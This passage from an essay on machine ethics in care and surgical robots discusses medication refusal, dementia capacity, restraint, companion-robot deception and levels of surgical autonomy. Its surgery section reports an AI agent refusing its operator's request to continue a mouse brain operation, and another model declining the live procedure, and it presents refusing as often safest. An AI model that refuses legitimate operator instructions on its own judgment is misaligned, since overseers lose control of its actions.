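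This robot's designers set most of its numbers. Obeying the resident adds 1 to the autonomy score, only recording a missed dose adds 0.5, and reporting the resident subtracts 0.7. Each further reminder subtracts another 0.1, so seven follow-up reminders count as much against autonomy as one report. The expert opinions come from a single practitioner with more than ten years' experience in care facilities. Anyone can inspect and change these figures, which is an advantage over a trained network, but they aren't based on what residents say about being reminded or reported.

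Sliding scales are also too coarse for some people. If untreated pain makes a resident fall, his carers might want the robot to be strict about painkillers but relaxed about blood-pressure tablets. Ramanayake and Nallur concede that their present robot cannot be set to do this.

Some designers use language models to make ethical decisions. Ramanayake and Nallur group these with other systems that learn good conduct only from examples, which they say lose consistency and predictability. A more limited use seems promising, in which a language model works out whether "later" means after this phone call or not today, and passes the answer to a separate rule that people can read. The robot would then understand refusals better without the language model deciding how much a refusal counts. The model's mistakes would still matter, since if it misheard "I already took it," the robot could send a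 nurse unnecessarily.

### From the ethical governor to Parkinson's care

Arkin worked with Jaeeun Shim on the version of his ethical governor for people with early Parkinson's disease and their carers. The disease stiffens the muscles of the face, so a patient may look bored or hostile when he is neither. His carer may take this personally and become impatient with him, and he may withdraw. The robot intervenes to protect both people's dignity.

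The governor here monitors how two people treat each other and prompts the robot to act, whereas a weapon's governor blocks attacks. A weapon is usually safer when it does nothing, so a designer can make inaction the default. A care robot has no such default, because a quarrel may get worse if the robot stays silent, but speaking up may humiliate a man in front of his wife.

The robot's rules are based on occupational therapy manuals, which reflect professional experience rather than a programmer's scores or one user's values. The manuals are a reasonable guide to what usually damages a relationship between patient and carer, but they are less reliable for a particular couple. Two people who have argued loudly and happily for forty years might trigger a rule about raised voices several times a day. The robot also can't settle who is right when patient and carer disagree, for example about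 whether the patient should still cook for himself. It can only help them to hear each other.

### Care-centred design

Aimee van Wynsberghe, who argues against artificial moral agents, has a method for designing care robots that leaves moral judgement with human carers. *Robot Care Ethics Between Autonomy and Vulnerability* (Pirni, Balistreri and colleagues, 2021) explains that she combines value sensitive design, which builds human values into technology from the start, with the care ethics of the political theorist Joan Tronto. Tronto divides care into four phases, each of which calls for a moral quality: noticing a need (attentiveness), taking responsibility for it (responsibility), doing the work (competence) and seeing how the person responds (responsiveness).

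A designer following van Wynsberghe studies how people carry out a care task before deciding what a robot should take over. A robot could lift a patient out of bed alone, but a nurse who does the lifting also touches him, talks to him and notices if he winces. Van Wynsberghe therefore sees advantages in an exoskeleton, a powered frame that the nurse wears, which reduces the strain on her back and keeps her in the room.

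Her paper *To Delegate or Not to Delegate* asks which care roles people can delegate to a robot, given that medicine and nursing depend on carers who can take moral responsibility for what they do. A robot can't take that responsibility, so a person should keep any role that requires it. With the refused dose, a robot could bring the tablets and sound a reminder at a time the resident and her nurse have agreed. It could also show the nurse that the box is still full, but the nurse would decide whether to phone, visit or do nothing.

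This avoids putting a number on autonomy, but it requires a nurse who has time to look. The Andersons and Misselhorn both start from a shortage of carers, although Misselhorn also suggests letting more people migrate to where care workers are needed. If the robot sends a message at three in the morning, the nurse may not see it until she wakes up. The delay hardly matters for a painkiller, but for insulin somebody has to decide in advance whether the robot should ring her, which again means weighing harm against intrusion.

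Pirni and colleagues doubt that care ethics without any principles can guide the design of machines. They propose two principles, autonomy and vulnerability, to orient designers rather than dictate what a robot does in each case. They also show that a principle cannot simply be to promote the patient's well-being, because designers would have to choose whether that meant years of life or also happiness and social contact, and how far ahead to count the effects.

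In *From Moral Will to Moral Skill*, a thesis at Delft University of Technology, Landuyt (2026) tried van Wynsberghe's method inside a commercial robotics company, where engineers were working on how a wheeled robot called Tiago should move around people in care settings. Interviews with 19 engineers and caregivers showed that the two groups interpreted the same care values differently. Landuyt also found that the method skipped the stage when engineers write the software, even though they make ethical choices then. For example, the planner that steers a robot down a corridor has numerical weights, which Landuyt calls the "magic numbers" of ethics, and they help determine how much the robot slows down to give someone room.

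So care-centred design still requires engineers to choose numbers, though it can make them write down their reasons. Landuyt then asked 20 people, including care receivers, caregivers and managers, to compare how the robot behaved in different settings. They judged identical behaviour differently depending on the setting. The study was small and tested movement rather than medicine, but it counts against any fixed score for intrusion. It also supports making robots adjustable, and Landuyt suggests future research on a tool that would let people adjust such parameters during design.

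### When the user and the family disagree

*The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots*, an article in Bioethics Today, mentions conflicting commands as a situation in which a robot especially needs ethical guidance. Such a conflict could arise when a widower stops taking his blood-pressure tablets because they make him dizzy. His daughter, who lives two hours away and pays for the robot, wants a message every time he misses a dose. He understands the risk and tells the robot not to send any.

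EthEl can notify relatives, but the Andersons' principle includes no duty towards them. A daughter's worry does not count in itself; EthEl notifies her if the predicted harm to her father is high enough. In effect, the doctor who enters that estimate decides between father and daughter. A frightened doctor who always entered the worst case would make the robot report almost every refusal.

The behavior of Ramanayake and Nallur's robot depends on who chooses its settings. They expect a care facility to choose them according to its own ethical requirements. In a private home, a daughter might choose them because her father finds the menus confusing. If she chose a setting that puts wellbeing first, the robot would report him to the care worker after one broken promise, and he might never learn that another setting existed.

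Misselhorn sides with the father. She counts relatives among those affected by care and would interview them about which values matter, but the avatar would use the user's own weighting of those values. She thinks an avatar might protect his autonomy better than relatives or human carers, who may be tempted to impose their own moral views. Her position is more convincing when he bears nearly all the risk than when his daughter has to give up her job to look after him following a stroke, although that would be a reason for her to talk to him rather than to have a machine report on him.

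Van Wynsberghe's approach would leave the people involved to settle the disagreement themselves. That is slower, but it may reveal that the dizziness behind the man's refusal is a sign his dose is too high, which every scoring system above would miss. He might be happy for the robot to tell his doctor about the dizziness but still refuse to let it send his daughter a list of missed tablets.

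## Care robots: dementia, restraint and deception

Misselhorn would give her moral avatar only to people who can still make fundamental decisions about their lives, which excludes many of the people who most need care. *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia* (Wang, Perugia and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 55 million people worldwide have a diagnosis of dementia. Before a robot can follow the wishes of someone with dementia, it has to determine whether those wishes should still decide what happens.

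Suppose a woman with moderate dementia puts on her coat at four in the afternoon and tells her care robot she is going to fetch her children from school. Her children are in their fifties. If she had said she wanted to go for a walk, it would be much less clear that anyone should stop her.

### Whether a wish still counts

Clinicians call the ability to make a particular decision *capacity*. *Designing Consent Processes for Research With Older Adults*, a guide for researchers, divides it into four abilities. The table combines these with the checks described in *Assessment of decisional capacity*, a review of assessment instruments, and adds what software might contribute.

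| Ability | What a clinician checks | What a machine could do | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Whether she can explain the illness, the options and their risks | Give the facts in plain words and compare her answers with them | A right answer in unusual words |
| Appreciation | Whether she accepts that the facts apply to her and can foresee the consequences | Record what she says about her own case | Whether her distrust of the staff is a symptom or well founded |
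| Reasoning | Whether she can weigh the options by their effect on her own life | Point out contradictions | Reasons that make sense only to someone who knows her history |
| Choice | Whether she can state a decision consistently | Ask again at other hours and log the answers | Whether she changed her mind or lost the thread |

A machine would be best at checking whether a person can state a choice, but that ability is the weakest evidence that they can consent. In *Anxiety Impacts Consent Capacity to Treatment in Alzheimer's Disease*, most participants could say which treatment they wanted, but they scored less than half the necessary marks on understanding the alternatives, risks and benefits, and on comparing options and working out consequences. A robot that treated every clear "no" as a competent refusal would often be wrong about such patients.

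A diagnosis does not settle whether someone can make a decision, since people with moderate dementia differ in how far they can take part in decisions. A cognitive test score is not enough either, according to *Considerations for legal, ethical, and effective practice in dementia research*. The same person may have capacity for one decision and lack it for another, and a riskier decision can call for a higher standard. The woman in the coat might be able to refuse lunch but not to decide to cross a main road alone, so a robot that applied one cut-off to both decisions would be too strict about lunch or too lax about the road.

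A person's capacity to make decisions also fluctuates. In *Healthcare decision-making capacity in old age*, a health professional remembers a patient who barely spoke at one appointment and could not decide anything, but at another asked questions and made decisions. A robot could track these changes better than a clinic because it is present all day. It could tell a nurse that a patient is usually clearest mid-morning, and the nurse could save important questions for then.

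Researchers in Türkiye tested how well three chatbots judge legal capacity (Aydogan, Sevindik and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment*). They gave the chatbots summaries of 234 cases that courts had referred to a hospital board of specialists. The best chatbot agreed with the board in 86.3% of cases. However, the board had recommended full guardianship in 65.8% of cases, so a program that always gave that answer would have agreed with the board that often.

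The chatbots did much worse on 27 cases in which the board had recommended a more limited measure for people who need help because of age or illness. They agreed with the board only about 30% of the time and mostly chose full guardianship instead. This was partly because the case summaries did not record whether the person had asked for protection, which the limited measure requires. Specialists had written the summaries, so the chatbots never had to question a frightened or silent patient. A safety check for recommendations that lacked justification or ignored gentler options flagged only 4 of 702 outputs. A care robot with the same bias would keep the door shut too often, and checking its stated reasons might not reveal the problem.

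### Locked doors and withheld food

Li (2022), in *Reconceptualizing Autonomy in Elderly Care in the Robot Era*, discusses a robot that stops someone leaving a building. If the person cannot make safe decisions, letting the robot decide may enhance her autonomy, but it also takes a free decision away from her. The first claim stretches the word "autonomy", because keeping the woman off the road preserves her ability to make choices tomorrow, but so would locking her in permanently. A better defence of stopping her is that her wish to leave depends on a false belief. She wants to collect her children, and walking to the school will not achieve that.

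One argument against letting the robot lock the door is that it may be mistaken. The woman's daughter may really be waiting outside, or there may be a fire in the kitchen. Even when the robot is right, the woman finds a machine blocking her way and may not understand why. Before locking the door, the robot could ask where she is going, offer her tea, or walk with her while it calls a neighbour. Each of these gives someone a few more minutes to arrive, which weakens the argument that there is no time to ask anyone.

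Verbal help can be graded in a similar way. *Integrating Reinforcement Learning and AI Agents for Adaptive Robotic Interaction and Assistance* (2025) describes a system that helps a person with daily tasks by stating the task, encouraging her, asking a question as a cue or giving a direct instruction. She can ignore all four, so the robot does not need to assess her capacity before it speaks.

Robots can also restrain people without anyone deciding to restrain them. A carer in a nursing home in Suzhou told Li about a toileting robot that a company had brought in for a trial. Users had to lie still in a particular position while it rubbed against their skin, and the carers ended up doing the job themselves.

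A care robot's refusal to fetch something may be as restrictive as a locked door if the person cannot fetch it himself. Robohub ran a poll about Jack, who has lost the use of his right side after a stroke and needs help with meals. His doctor has advised a healthy diet, but Jack tells his care robot to bring him junk food. If Jack could easily get to the kitchen, a refusal would amount to advice, but for him it may be a ban. The poll drew 325 responses on this case and a similar one about an alcoholic, and people's answers depended significantly on who owned the robot. Ownership may determine whose orders the robot accepts, but it does not affect whether Jack is able to choose his own dinner.

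Dementia strengthens the case for a robot withholding something when a person asks again because he has forgotten what he has already had. A man who orders a third whisky without remembering the first two has not chosen to drink three. The robot could tell him about the others and ask whether he still wants it. If he immediately forgets what the robot told him, a carer has to decide, preferably in advance.

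### Forced medication

Insisting that a patient take medicine can mean anything from a second reminder to physical force. In *Moral psychology of nursing robots*, Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues studied how people react to force. In their story, set in 2035, a doctor orders a human or robot nurse to make sure that an unwilling patient takes his medicine, because he might otherwise be in danger. The nurse has information that the medicine is not absolutely necessary, and either medicates him by force or respects his refusal.

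An anthropologist first read 30 residents of nine Finnish care homes a version in which a robot nurse uses force on a patient. The residents' average age was 80. Many were so troubled by the patient's loss of autonomy that they forgot the nurse was a robot. Some thought force by a human would be worse, because a human knows what she is doing. Many others said they could at least ask a human for her reasons. A robot could also recite the doctor's reasons, but a 91-year-old woman said she would not know whether the doctor had really given the order.

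In four experiments, each participant read one version and rated the nurse's conduct from 1 to 7 on ten items. The table shows how much lower the robot scored than the human when both used force.

| People analysed | What else varied | How much lower the robot scored |
|---|---|---|
| 135 library visitors | Nothing | 0.97 |
| 981 people online | The nurse's competence | 0.58 if competent, 0.68 if not |
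| 267 library visitors | Whether the patient was alive the next day | 0.56 if alive, 0.70 if dead |
| 500 people online | Whether the doctor was a human or an AI | 1.44 |

When the nurse respected the refusal, participants generally rated the robot and the human about equally. They mostly disapproved of force by human nurses too, although they preferred that an incompetent human nurse obey the doctor. The extra disapproval of the robot was fairly small, but it appeared in all four experiments and did not depend on participants thinking the robot was incompetent.

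In this story, respecting the patient also means disobeying an order, so some participants may just have liked a robot that defies a doctor. The medicine was also not strictly necessary, which makes the refusal easy to accept. The experiments did not vary the patient's capacity either, so they leave open what people would think if a confused patient needed the drug to survive. Laakasuo and colleagues cite earlier work by Vanderelst and Willems in which people's ratings varied with how severe the illness was and whether the robot repeated its request or used force.

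### Deception and isolation

The gentlest way to keep the woman indoors might be to tell her the children are already home. Human carers sometimes tell lies like this. Wang and colleagues describe a man whose wife became upset whenever he said goodbye, so he told her he was going shopping. They also cite a ranking by Dresser that begins with distraction and redirection and accepts outright lies only as a last resort to protect the person from harm.

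A robot could probably manage the milder methods, such as asking the woman about her children. Lying is harder to delegate, because someone has to judge whether she will find out and stop trusting the people around her. Telling a robot to promote her welfare would not prevent bad lies. Pirni and colleagues ask whether a robot with that goal would deceive a patient about a terminal illness.

Critics of companion robots think the robots deceive people even without telling lies. Sparrow argues that a robot pet benefits its owner only if she deludes herself about what it is. According to Wang and colleagues, Noel Sharkey and Amanda Sharkey hold that giving a robot the appearance of mental states is deceptive in itself, because the robot has no thoughts or experiences. Sorell and Draper call it deception only if the robot's design leads someone to believe that it is a real person or animal. Coeckelbergh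 holds that whether deception occurs depends on the user, the robot and the people around them.

These definitions lead to different conclusions about a woman who strokes a robot cat and says that it must be hungry. For the Sharkeys, the cat's lifelike behaviour is deceptive in itself. For Sorell and Draper, it matters whether she is playing along, as people do with dolls, or thinks the cat is alive. Dementia can make that hard to find out, and her belief may change during the afternoon.

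Staff can strengthen or weaken the illusion that a robot is alive. Wang and colleagues reviewed 26 studies, 13 of which reported how staff or researchers talked about the robot during sessions. In eight, they explained that it was a machine or took a neutral approach, while in five they kept up the illusion. In one study of the robot seal Paro, carers did both, explaining the sensors in its whiskers but also speaking of its love for the person. Participants still found comfort in Paro, so telling people about the machinery does not seem to remove the benefit. But because the carers did both, we can't tell how much the illusion contributed.

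The Sharkeys also worry that robots will reduce older people's human contact. The usual reply is that the comfort robots give is real and that the alternative is often no company at all. Li cites an estimate that the world is short of 5.9 million nurses, so the second point is true for many people. But introducing a robot can itself change how much human company residents get. Japan has been promoting care robots to reduce staff workload, according to *Nurses’ awareness of ethical issues relating to medical and caregiving robots* (2026). If a robot saves a nurse an hour, the manager can let her spend it talking to residents or cut it from the rota.

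In *When Should We Use Care Robots?*, Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe (2015) distinguish activities done to achieve some further result from those done mainly for their own sake, such as spending time with friends. They would let robots take over the parts of care that aim at a result. Calming a frightened woman at night is partly such a task, and a robot cat may do it well. A visit from her daughter is different, because part of its value is that her daughter is the one who came.

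### Whether companion robots help

Wang and colleagues reviewed studies of 558 people with dementia, and many of the studies reported benefits. In one lasting up to eight months, 83 people received robot cats and dogs, and loneliness and psychiatric symptoms decreased. A two-month study of a talking robot called Mario, with 38 participants, reported less loneliness and a better quality of life. Agitation fell significantly in a seven-week study of only nine people, and two other studies that reported less agitation had four and five participants. For the largest study, in which 138 people spent time with Paro over ten weeks, the review lists only differences between individuals.

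The review's table of outcomes records what improved but not by how much, so it does not show whether a resident or nurse would notice the change. The review also gives little information about people with severe dementia, who are the most likely to mistake a robot for something alive. The studies reported the severity of dementia for 164 participants, and only 22 of them had severe dementia.

Another person was also usually in the room. A carer, researcher or student was present during the sessions in 20 of the 22 studies that gave this information. A lonely person may have enjoyed the visitor as much as the robot. A fair test would give a comparison group the same visits with an ordinary soft toy. The current results give more support for using a robot during visits than for replacing visits with one.

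*Co-STAR* (2026) came closer to testing a robot on its own. Researchers left an autonomous robot that gives cognitive stimulation therapy in the homes of nine people with dementia for a week and asked them to use it every day. Only one person completed more than five sessions, and one completed none. The five who lived alone completed 14 sessions between them, while the four who lived with a partner or son completed 17. The sample is far too small for a firm conclusion, but it doesn't support the idea that people without company will use a robot most. Perhaps a partner or son reminded the others to use it.

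### What care robots do now

Li describes government support for care robots through a Japanese development programme from 2013, a Chinese action plan for 2017 to 2020 and European research funding over a similar period. *Robotics in Elderly Healthcare* (Khaksar, Saplacan and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 20 projects that ran between 2008 and 2021, many of them European. It included only systems that users could control and that had safety features such as an emergency stop. The robots' recurring functions were reminders, fall detection, health monitoring and video calls, which mostly pass on information that a person has to act on.

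During the COVID-19 pandemic, robots also disinfected rooms and delivered food and medicine, according to Li. Medical staff could check on patients remotely by operating the humanoid robot Pepper. Bioethics Today describes a more recent, small pilot study of Pepper providing conversation and emotional support for people with mild cognitive impairment. The study involved 11 older adults and 9 family carers.

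People still make the decisions that restrict someone's freedom. *Medication refusal in residential aged care homes* (2026) notes that staff usually give out medicines in care homes. Little research exists on what happens when residents refuse them. In Türkiye, the specialists' board only advises on guardianship, and a court decides. The United Nations disability convention encourages supported decision-making, in which others help a person decide instead of deciding for her. Even for the week-long *Co-STAR* trial, the researchers relied on dementia care managers to help find people able to consent.

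## Surgical robots: which parts of an operation a machine may decide

Unlike most care robots, which only pass on information, some surgical robots already cut into patients while the surgeon watches. They remove bone or prostate tissue according to a plan that a surgeon has approved, so they decide much less than "autonomous" suggests.

### Six levels of autonomy

In 2017 the engineer Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues proposed a scale of autonomy for surgical robots, adapted from the one for self-driving cars. The table draws on the description of the scale in *Autonomous Robotic Surgery* and on *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024), which sorts real devices using a version of it.

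| Level | What the machine does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no autonomy | Nothing by itself | Scissors in a surgeon's hand |
| 1: robot assistance | Helps while the surgeon controls it continuously | The da Vinci, which a surgeon steers from a console |
| 2: task autonomy | Carries out one task that the surgeon has planned | AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a jet of water |
| 3: conditional autonomy | Draws up a plan for this patient and carries it out once the surgeon approves | TSolution One, which mills bone for knee and hip implants |
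| 4: high autonomy | Also changes the plan during the operation, with a surgeon overseeing it | A future robot that removes a tumour and adapts to what it finds |
| 5: full autonomy | Operates with no human help | None |

Reviewers disagree about how much autonomy some machines have. *A Digital Twin Approach for Contextual Assistance for Surgeons* rates robots that take blood samples as high as level 4. *Surgery 4.0* also puts laser eye surgery and bone milling at level 4, although Lee and colleagues rate a bone-milling robot at level 3. *Surgery 4.0* seems to base its ratings on who does the cutting, but a laser that follows a programmed sequence makes no decisions, even if nobody is guiding it by hand.

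An international technical standard divides the work into four functions. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* lists them as generating the options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. A surgeon can leave the execution entirely to a machine and still select the option.

### Robots that doctors already use

Lee and colleagues searched the records of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and found 49 surgical robots cleared for sale between 2015 and 2023. Of these, 42 were at level 1, four at level 2 and three at level 3. None was at level 4 or 5. A later review, *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, still relies on this count.

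Besides TSolution One, the level 3 robots were the iSR'obot Mona Lisa 2.0, which proposes where to take samples from the prostate and positions the needle guide, and the ARTAS iX, which harvests hair follicles for transplants. All three do narrow jobs. Bone is also easier for a robot to work on than soft tissue, because it keeps its shape during milling, whereas a bowel stretches and slides when an instrument touches it.

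For most soft-tissue surgery, companies still sell robots that a surgeon controls. In November 2026, Medtronic (2026) announced that the FDA had cleared its Hugo robot, which a surgeon controls from a console, for gallbladder removal and other general surgery.

### Stitching a pig's bowel

The best-known early work on soft tissue used the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), built by a team at Johns Hopkins University. In 2016 the team reported that STAR had stitched together two sections of intestine held steady for the robot. *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis* (Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues, 2022) described a keyhole version of the same operation.

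People prepared much of the 2022 operation. According to Fierce Biotech's *Johns Hopkins’ AI-powered, voice-controlled robot performs autonomous surgery*, it relied on specially marked tissue and a surgical plan set in advance. After a person approved the plan, the robot tracked the tissue and placed the stitches. ASME's *Robot Performs Laparoscopic Surgery* states that people supervised the operation, which news headlines described as surgery "without human guidance".

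STAR operated on four living pigs, and the senior researcher, Axel Krieger, said in Robotics 24/7's *Johns Hopkins STAR Performs First Robotic Laparascopic Surgery Without Human Guidance* that its results were significantly better than those of humans doing the same procedure. Saeidi (2021) had already reported in *Breaking Barriers in Robotic Soft Tissue Surgery* that the robot worked more consistently and accurately than expert surgeons on tissue outside the body. However, *Artificial intelligence in improving the outcome of surgical treatment in colorectal cancer* notes that in living animals the robot placed only about 66% of its stitches correctly at the first attempt. The finished join can still be excellent because a misplaced stitch can usually be redone, unlike a cut to the wrong vessel.

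### Clipping and cutting at the gallbladder

Krieger's group then built a robot that learns from demonstrations and needs less preparation. Kim, Chen and colleagues (*SRT-H*, 2025) tested it on one phase of gallbladder removal, in which the surgeon clips a duct and an artery shut and then cuts them. *ImitateCholec*, which describes training recordings for this phase, divides the phase into 17 tasks.

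The system uses a planner to turn camera images into an instruction in words, and a second program to turn that instruction into movement. When the planner detects a mistake, it replaces the instruction with a correction such as "move the left gripper closer to me". The team's project page, *SRT-H* (2025), reports that people recorded about 18,000 demonstrations on more than 30 pig gallbladders. In some, they deliberately put the instruments in a bad position and showed how to recover. In one filmed example, the clip applier moves toward both tubes at once, and the planner redirects it to one.

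Correcting errors matters because small error rates add up over a long procedure. If a robot succeeds at each task 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will complete all 17 tasks in only 42% of operations. If it also detects and corrects nine out of ten of its errors, it will complete them in 92%.

SRT-H succeeded on all eight gallbladders it had not seen before, and nobody intervened. But a robot that failed on one gallbladder in ten would still have a 43% chance of succeeding on all eight. The gallbladders had also been removed from the animals, so they did not bleed or move with breathing. To compare the robot with a surgeon on the same tissue, the team altered the robot's instruments so that they made the movements of clipping and cutting without actually clipping or cutting the tissue. The robot was slower than the surgeon.

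### Tests in living animals since then

The Shanghai company MicroPort MedBot says its Toumai robot clamped and cut the bile duct of a living 30-kilogram pig. According to the company, the robot got 88% of the procedure right at the first attempt and then corrected the rest (News of Bahrain, *Chinese Robot Makes History by Completing Autonomous Surgery Without Human Intervention*). The Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) reports that its system held back tissue, picked up gauze and clipped blood vessels in a living animal. Both accounts come from the organisations that built the robots.

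NDTV's *An AI Agent Just Performed A Brain Operation* describes an experiment on a mouse with epilepsy, as told by Gabriel Ocana-Santero, who runs the company Exin Therapeutics. His team gave an AI agent a list of 19 possible gene therapies. The agent chose one, worked out from scientific papers where to inject it, and controlled the injecting rig while checking a camera for bleeding. A human surgeon opened the skull, and a vet approved every irreversible step and held a switch that could cut the power. The mouse reportedly recovered, but nobody knows yet whether the therapy reduces its seizures.

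The table applies the standard's four functions to these machines.

| Machine | Generates options | Selects | Executes | Monitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Da Vinci | Surgeon | Surgeon | Surgeon, through the robot | Surgeon |
| AquaBeam | Surgeon | Surgeon | Robot | Surgeon |
| TSolution One | Software | Surgeon | Robot | Surgeon |
| STAR | Robot, within a set plan | A person approves | Robot | Robot and people |
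| SRT-H | Robot | Robot | Robot | Robot, with people able to correct it by voice |
| Exin's agent | Agent, from a list | Agent; vet approves irreversible steps | Agent, except for opening the skull | Agent and vet |

SRT-H selects its own next step, but people had already chosen the operation and demonstrated each task. Exin's agent decided much more, choosing both the therapy and the target. No comparable system has operated on a person's soft tissue. In December 2026, HuffPost Greece's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στο χειρουργείο* still described autonomous surgery as experimental.

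### What the robot predicts and what the patient has already decided

A surgical robot has to predict how the tissue will move and whether the join will hold when it places a stitch, and where the tissue will part when it makes a cut. *ProCut* (2026) describes a robot that estimates the line it has actually cut after each step and changes its path if that line has strayed from the plan. In ten trials on chicken skin, the robot succeeded five times without trouble and twice more after its estimate helped it recover. Two trials failed because the software misread the image, and one because the estimate was wrong.

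None of these predictions is about the patient's welfare. A robot joining two ends of bowel doesn't need information about how much the patient values a long life or fears a stoma bag. She weighed those things with her surgeon before agreeing to the operation, and the robot receives a single aim from that conversation. Stitches that are too loose may leak, and stitches that are too tight can cut off the blood supply. Both risks matter to her because they can keep the bowel from healing, so a surgeon can judge the robot's compromise by how well the bowel heals. The care robots had no such measure for deciding how often to remind someone.

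This division between the patient's decision and the robot's work depends on the operation going roughly as expected.

### Choices that arise on the operating table

In cancer surgery, choosing a measurement can involve a value judgement. *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (2026) concerns robots that would cut a tumour out of a kidney and leave the rest. Such a robot needs to know the margin, which is the width of apparently healthy tissue to remove around the tumour. A wider margin makes it less likely that cancer remains, but leaves less working kidney. Someone with only one kidney might want a narrower margin. One earlier system treated tumours as flat shapes on the surface of a pig's tongue and cut to a width and depth that people had set. Whoever sets the margin decides how to weigh the risk of leaving cancer against the loss of kidney, much as whoever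 rated the convoy in Arkin's simulation decided how much civilian harm was acceptable.

If the surgeon and patient set the margin beforehand, the robot only has to keep to it. But suppose the camera shows a second tumour that the scans missed. The robot could leave it, take a sample, or remove it along with more of the kidney. The patient agreed to lose part of a kidney, but perhaps only because she expected to keep most of it. Better predictions about the tumour would help, but they would not show whether she would rather accept a higher risk of cancer or of needing dialysis.

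Speed can conflict with function too. In thyroid surgery, a nerve that moves the vocal cords runs close to the gland. Working slowly may protect the nerve, but it prolongs the anaesthetic, which is riskier for a patient with a weak heart. A singer might accept that risk to protect their voice, while a patient who mainly wants to be home for his daughter's wedding might not. A robot programmed only to finish quickly, or only to spare nerves, would operate on both patients the same way despite their different priorities.

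Stopping is also a decision, and it can endanger the patient, as when a surgical robot freezes after cutting a duct and before closing it. In the mouse experiment, the rig's calibration drifted and its software calculated a target 34 millimetres away, although the rig could move only 30. The agent stopped and refused to try a third time, even when its operator asked it to continue. Stopping was sensible because the needle had not moved. Refusing is often safest before an operation starts. Opus 5, one of the other Anthropic models that Ocana-Santero's team had tried, completed a practice run on graph paper but declined the live operation because an interruption could leave a needle in the animal's brain.

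Software can easily detect a distance outside the permitted range. An unexpected tumour may be harder to detect, because the program may have no category for what the camera shows. When researchers added red dye to imitate blood, SRT-H kept working well although it had not trained on that appearance. This is useful when the unfamiliar sight is harmless, but a robot that keeps operating in unfamiliar scenes also needs a way to detect those that should make it stop. Mark Waser, in the essay collection *Machine Medical Ethics* (van Rysewyk and Pontier, 2015), asks for medical machines that can recognise when a situation is beyond their expertise and needs a human specialist.

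### What the patient would have to agree to

Before an operation, surgeons commonly ask patients what they may do if they find something unexpected. A patient who answers "whatever you think best" is trusting a person she has met, who can explain the decision to her afterwards. Her answer probably does not give permission for software to make that decision.

Before a patient consents to a more autonomous robot, the surgeon would therefore have to tell her which steps the robot carries out and how far it may depart from the plan without asking. The surgeon would also have to discuss foreseeable conflicts with her, such as between preserving kidney function and reducing cancer risk, and record what she prefers. She should also know who will take over if the robot stops, and whether anyone has tested it on people or only on pigs.

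No list of a patient's preferences will cover every complication, and a frightened patient cannot be expected to rank twenty of them the evening before surgery. For anything the list leaves out, the robot could bring the operation to a safe point and ask the surgeon. She may not know what the patient would want either, but she can sometimes call the family or close the wound and wait until the patient is awake. When a surgeon is in the room, lack of time justifies delegating only the responses needed within seconds, such as pressing on a bleeding vessel.

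Tatjana Kochetkova, in the same collection as Waser, would limit medical machines to cases that professional codes of conduct already settle. This resembles the Andersons' test of whether ethicists agree. Her limit would probably allow a robot to control sudden bleeding, but not to decide whether the singer's voice is worth another hour of anaesthetic. One weakness is that a code may clearly require the surgeon to respect the patient's wishes without helping a machine find out what they are.

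### Precision, access and emergencies

*At the cutting edge* (Khanna, Raison and colleagues, 2025) reports that supporters of autonomous surgery hope for better precision, fewer errors and improved outcomes. Surgeons differ in skill and get tired, and a remote-controlled robot cannot fully remove either problem because a surgeon still makes every movement. STAR's consistency supports this hope for one repetitive task, but it provides little evidence about the rest of an operation, where the hard part may be recognising what is under the instrument.

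The other main argument is that autonomous robots could widen access to surgery. *ImitateCholec* begins from a worldwide shortage of skilled surgeons, and Saeidi suggests that autonomous robots could give more patients a standard technique. But every robot at levels 2 and 3 still needs a surgeon to approve its plan and watch, even if it saves her effort. The argument is most attractive for hospitals without surgeons, but they would benefit only if a less specialised doctor could supervise the machine. An emergency would also be most dangerous there, because that doctor might be unable to finish the operation by hand.

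A small trial will probably not include a rare case, such as a patient with an artery in an unusual place, and a robot that learns from demonstrations may not have been trained on one. The robot would then hand over to a surgeon at the most difficult moment of the operation, and the surgeon may be out of practice because the robot does the routine cases.

Remote control might bring surgery to distant patients without delegating any decisions. Surgeons at UC San Diego have operated through humanoid robots, and researchers there are exploring operations in remote communities, but the delay between the surgeon's movement and the robot's is still a problem. Adam Henschke argues in *Machine Medical Ethics* that when money is scarce, health systems should spend it on existing resources such as nurses before buying complex machines that serve a minority. A robot that needs an expensive operating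 theatre and a specialist to watch it may do little for patients who lack access to surgery.

### How a more autonomous robot would reach patients

The FDA classes all the surgical robots it has cleared as moderate-risk devices. Lee and colleagues found that 44 of the 49 went through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The other five used the De Novo route, for devices with no such equivalent. Only 19 had accompanying clinical test data, though these included all three level 3 robots.

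The 510(k) route can let autonomy increase gradually. Each new robot may differ only slightly from its predicate, until the latest does things that the original never did. Lee and colleagues call this "predicate creep", and software makes it more likely. The SRT-H team worked with da Vinci equipment, so a future company might add autonomous clipping to a robot that hospitals already own. Lee and colleagues ask whether a robot without machine learning can safely serve as the predicate for one that has it. They also found three robots whose makers advertised machine learning that the FDA's summaries did not mention.

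Some experts expect the FDA to treat robots at levels 4 and 5 as high-risk devices, which need premarket approval, its most demanding review. This would produce more evidence but add cost and delay, and smaller companies might drop out. There is also a legal difficulty, because the FDA regulates devices, while the medical profession is mainly responsible for overseeing the practice of medicine. A robot that decided by itself to remove a second tumour would arguably be practising medicine, and Lee and colleagues think medical societies would have to help evaluate it.

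A robot that chose its own margin around a kidney tumour would need a different kind of test from one that follows a surgeon's plan. After TSolution One has milled a bone, an examiner can compare the cavity with the plan that the surgeon approved. With no approved plan for the margin, someone would first have to decide how much kidney function to give up for a given reduction in the risk of cancer.

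## Triage and treatment choices: which measure of welfare the machine uses

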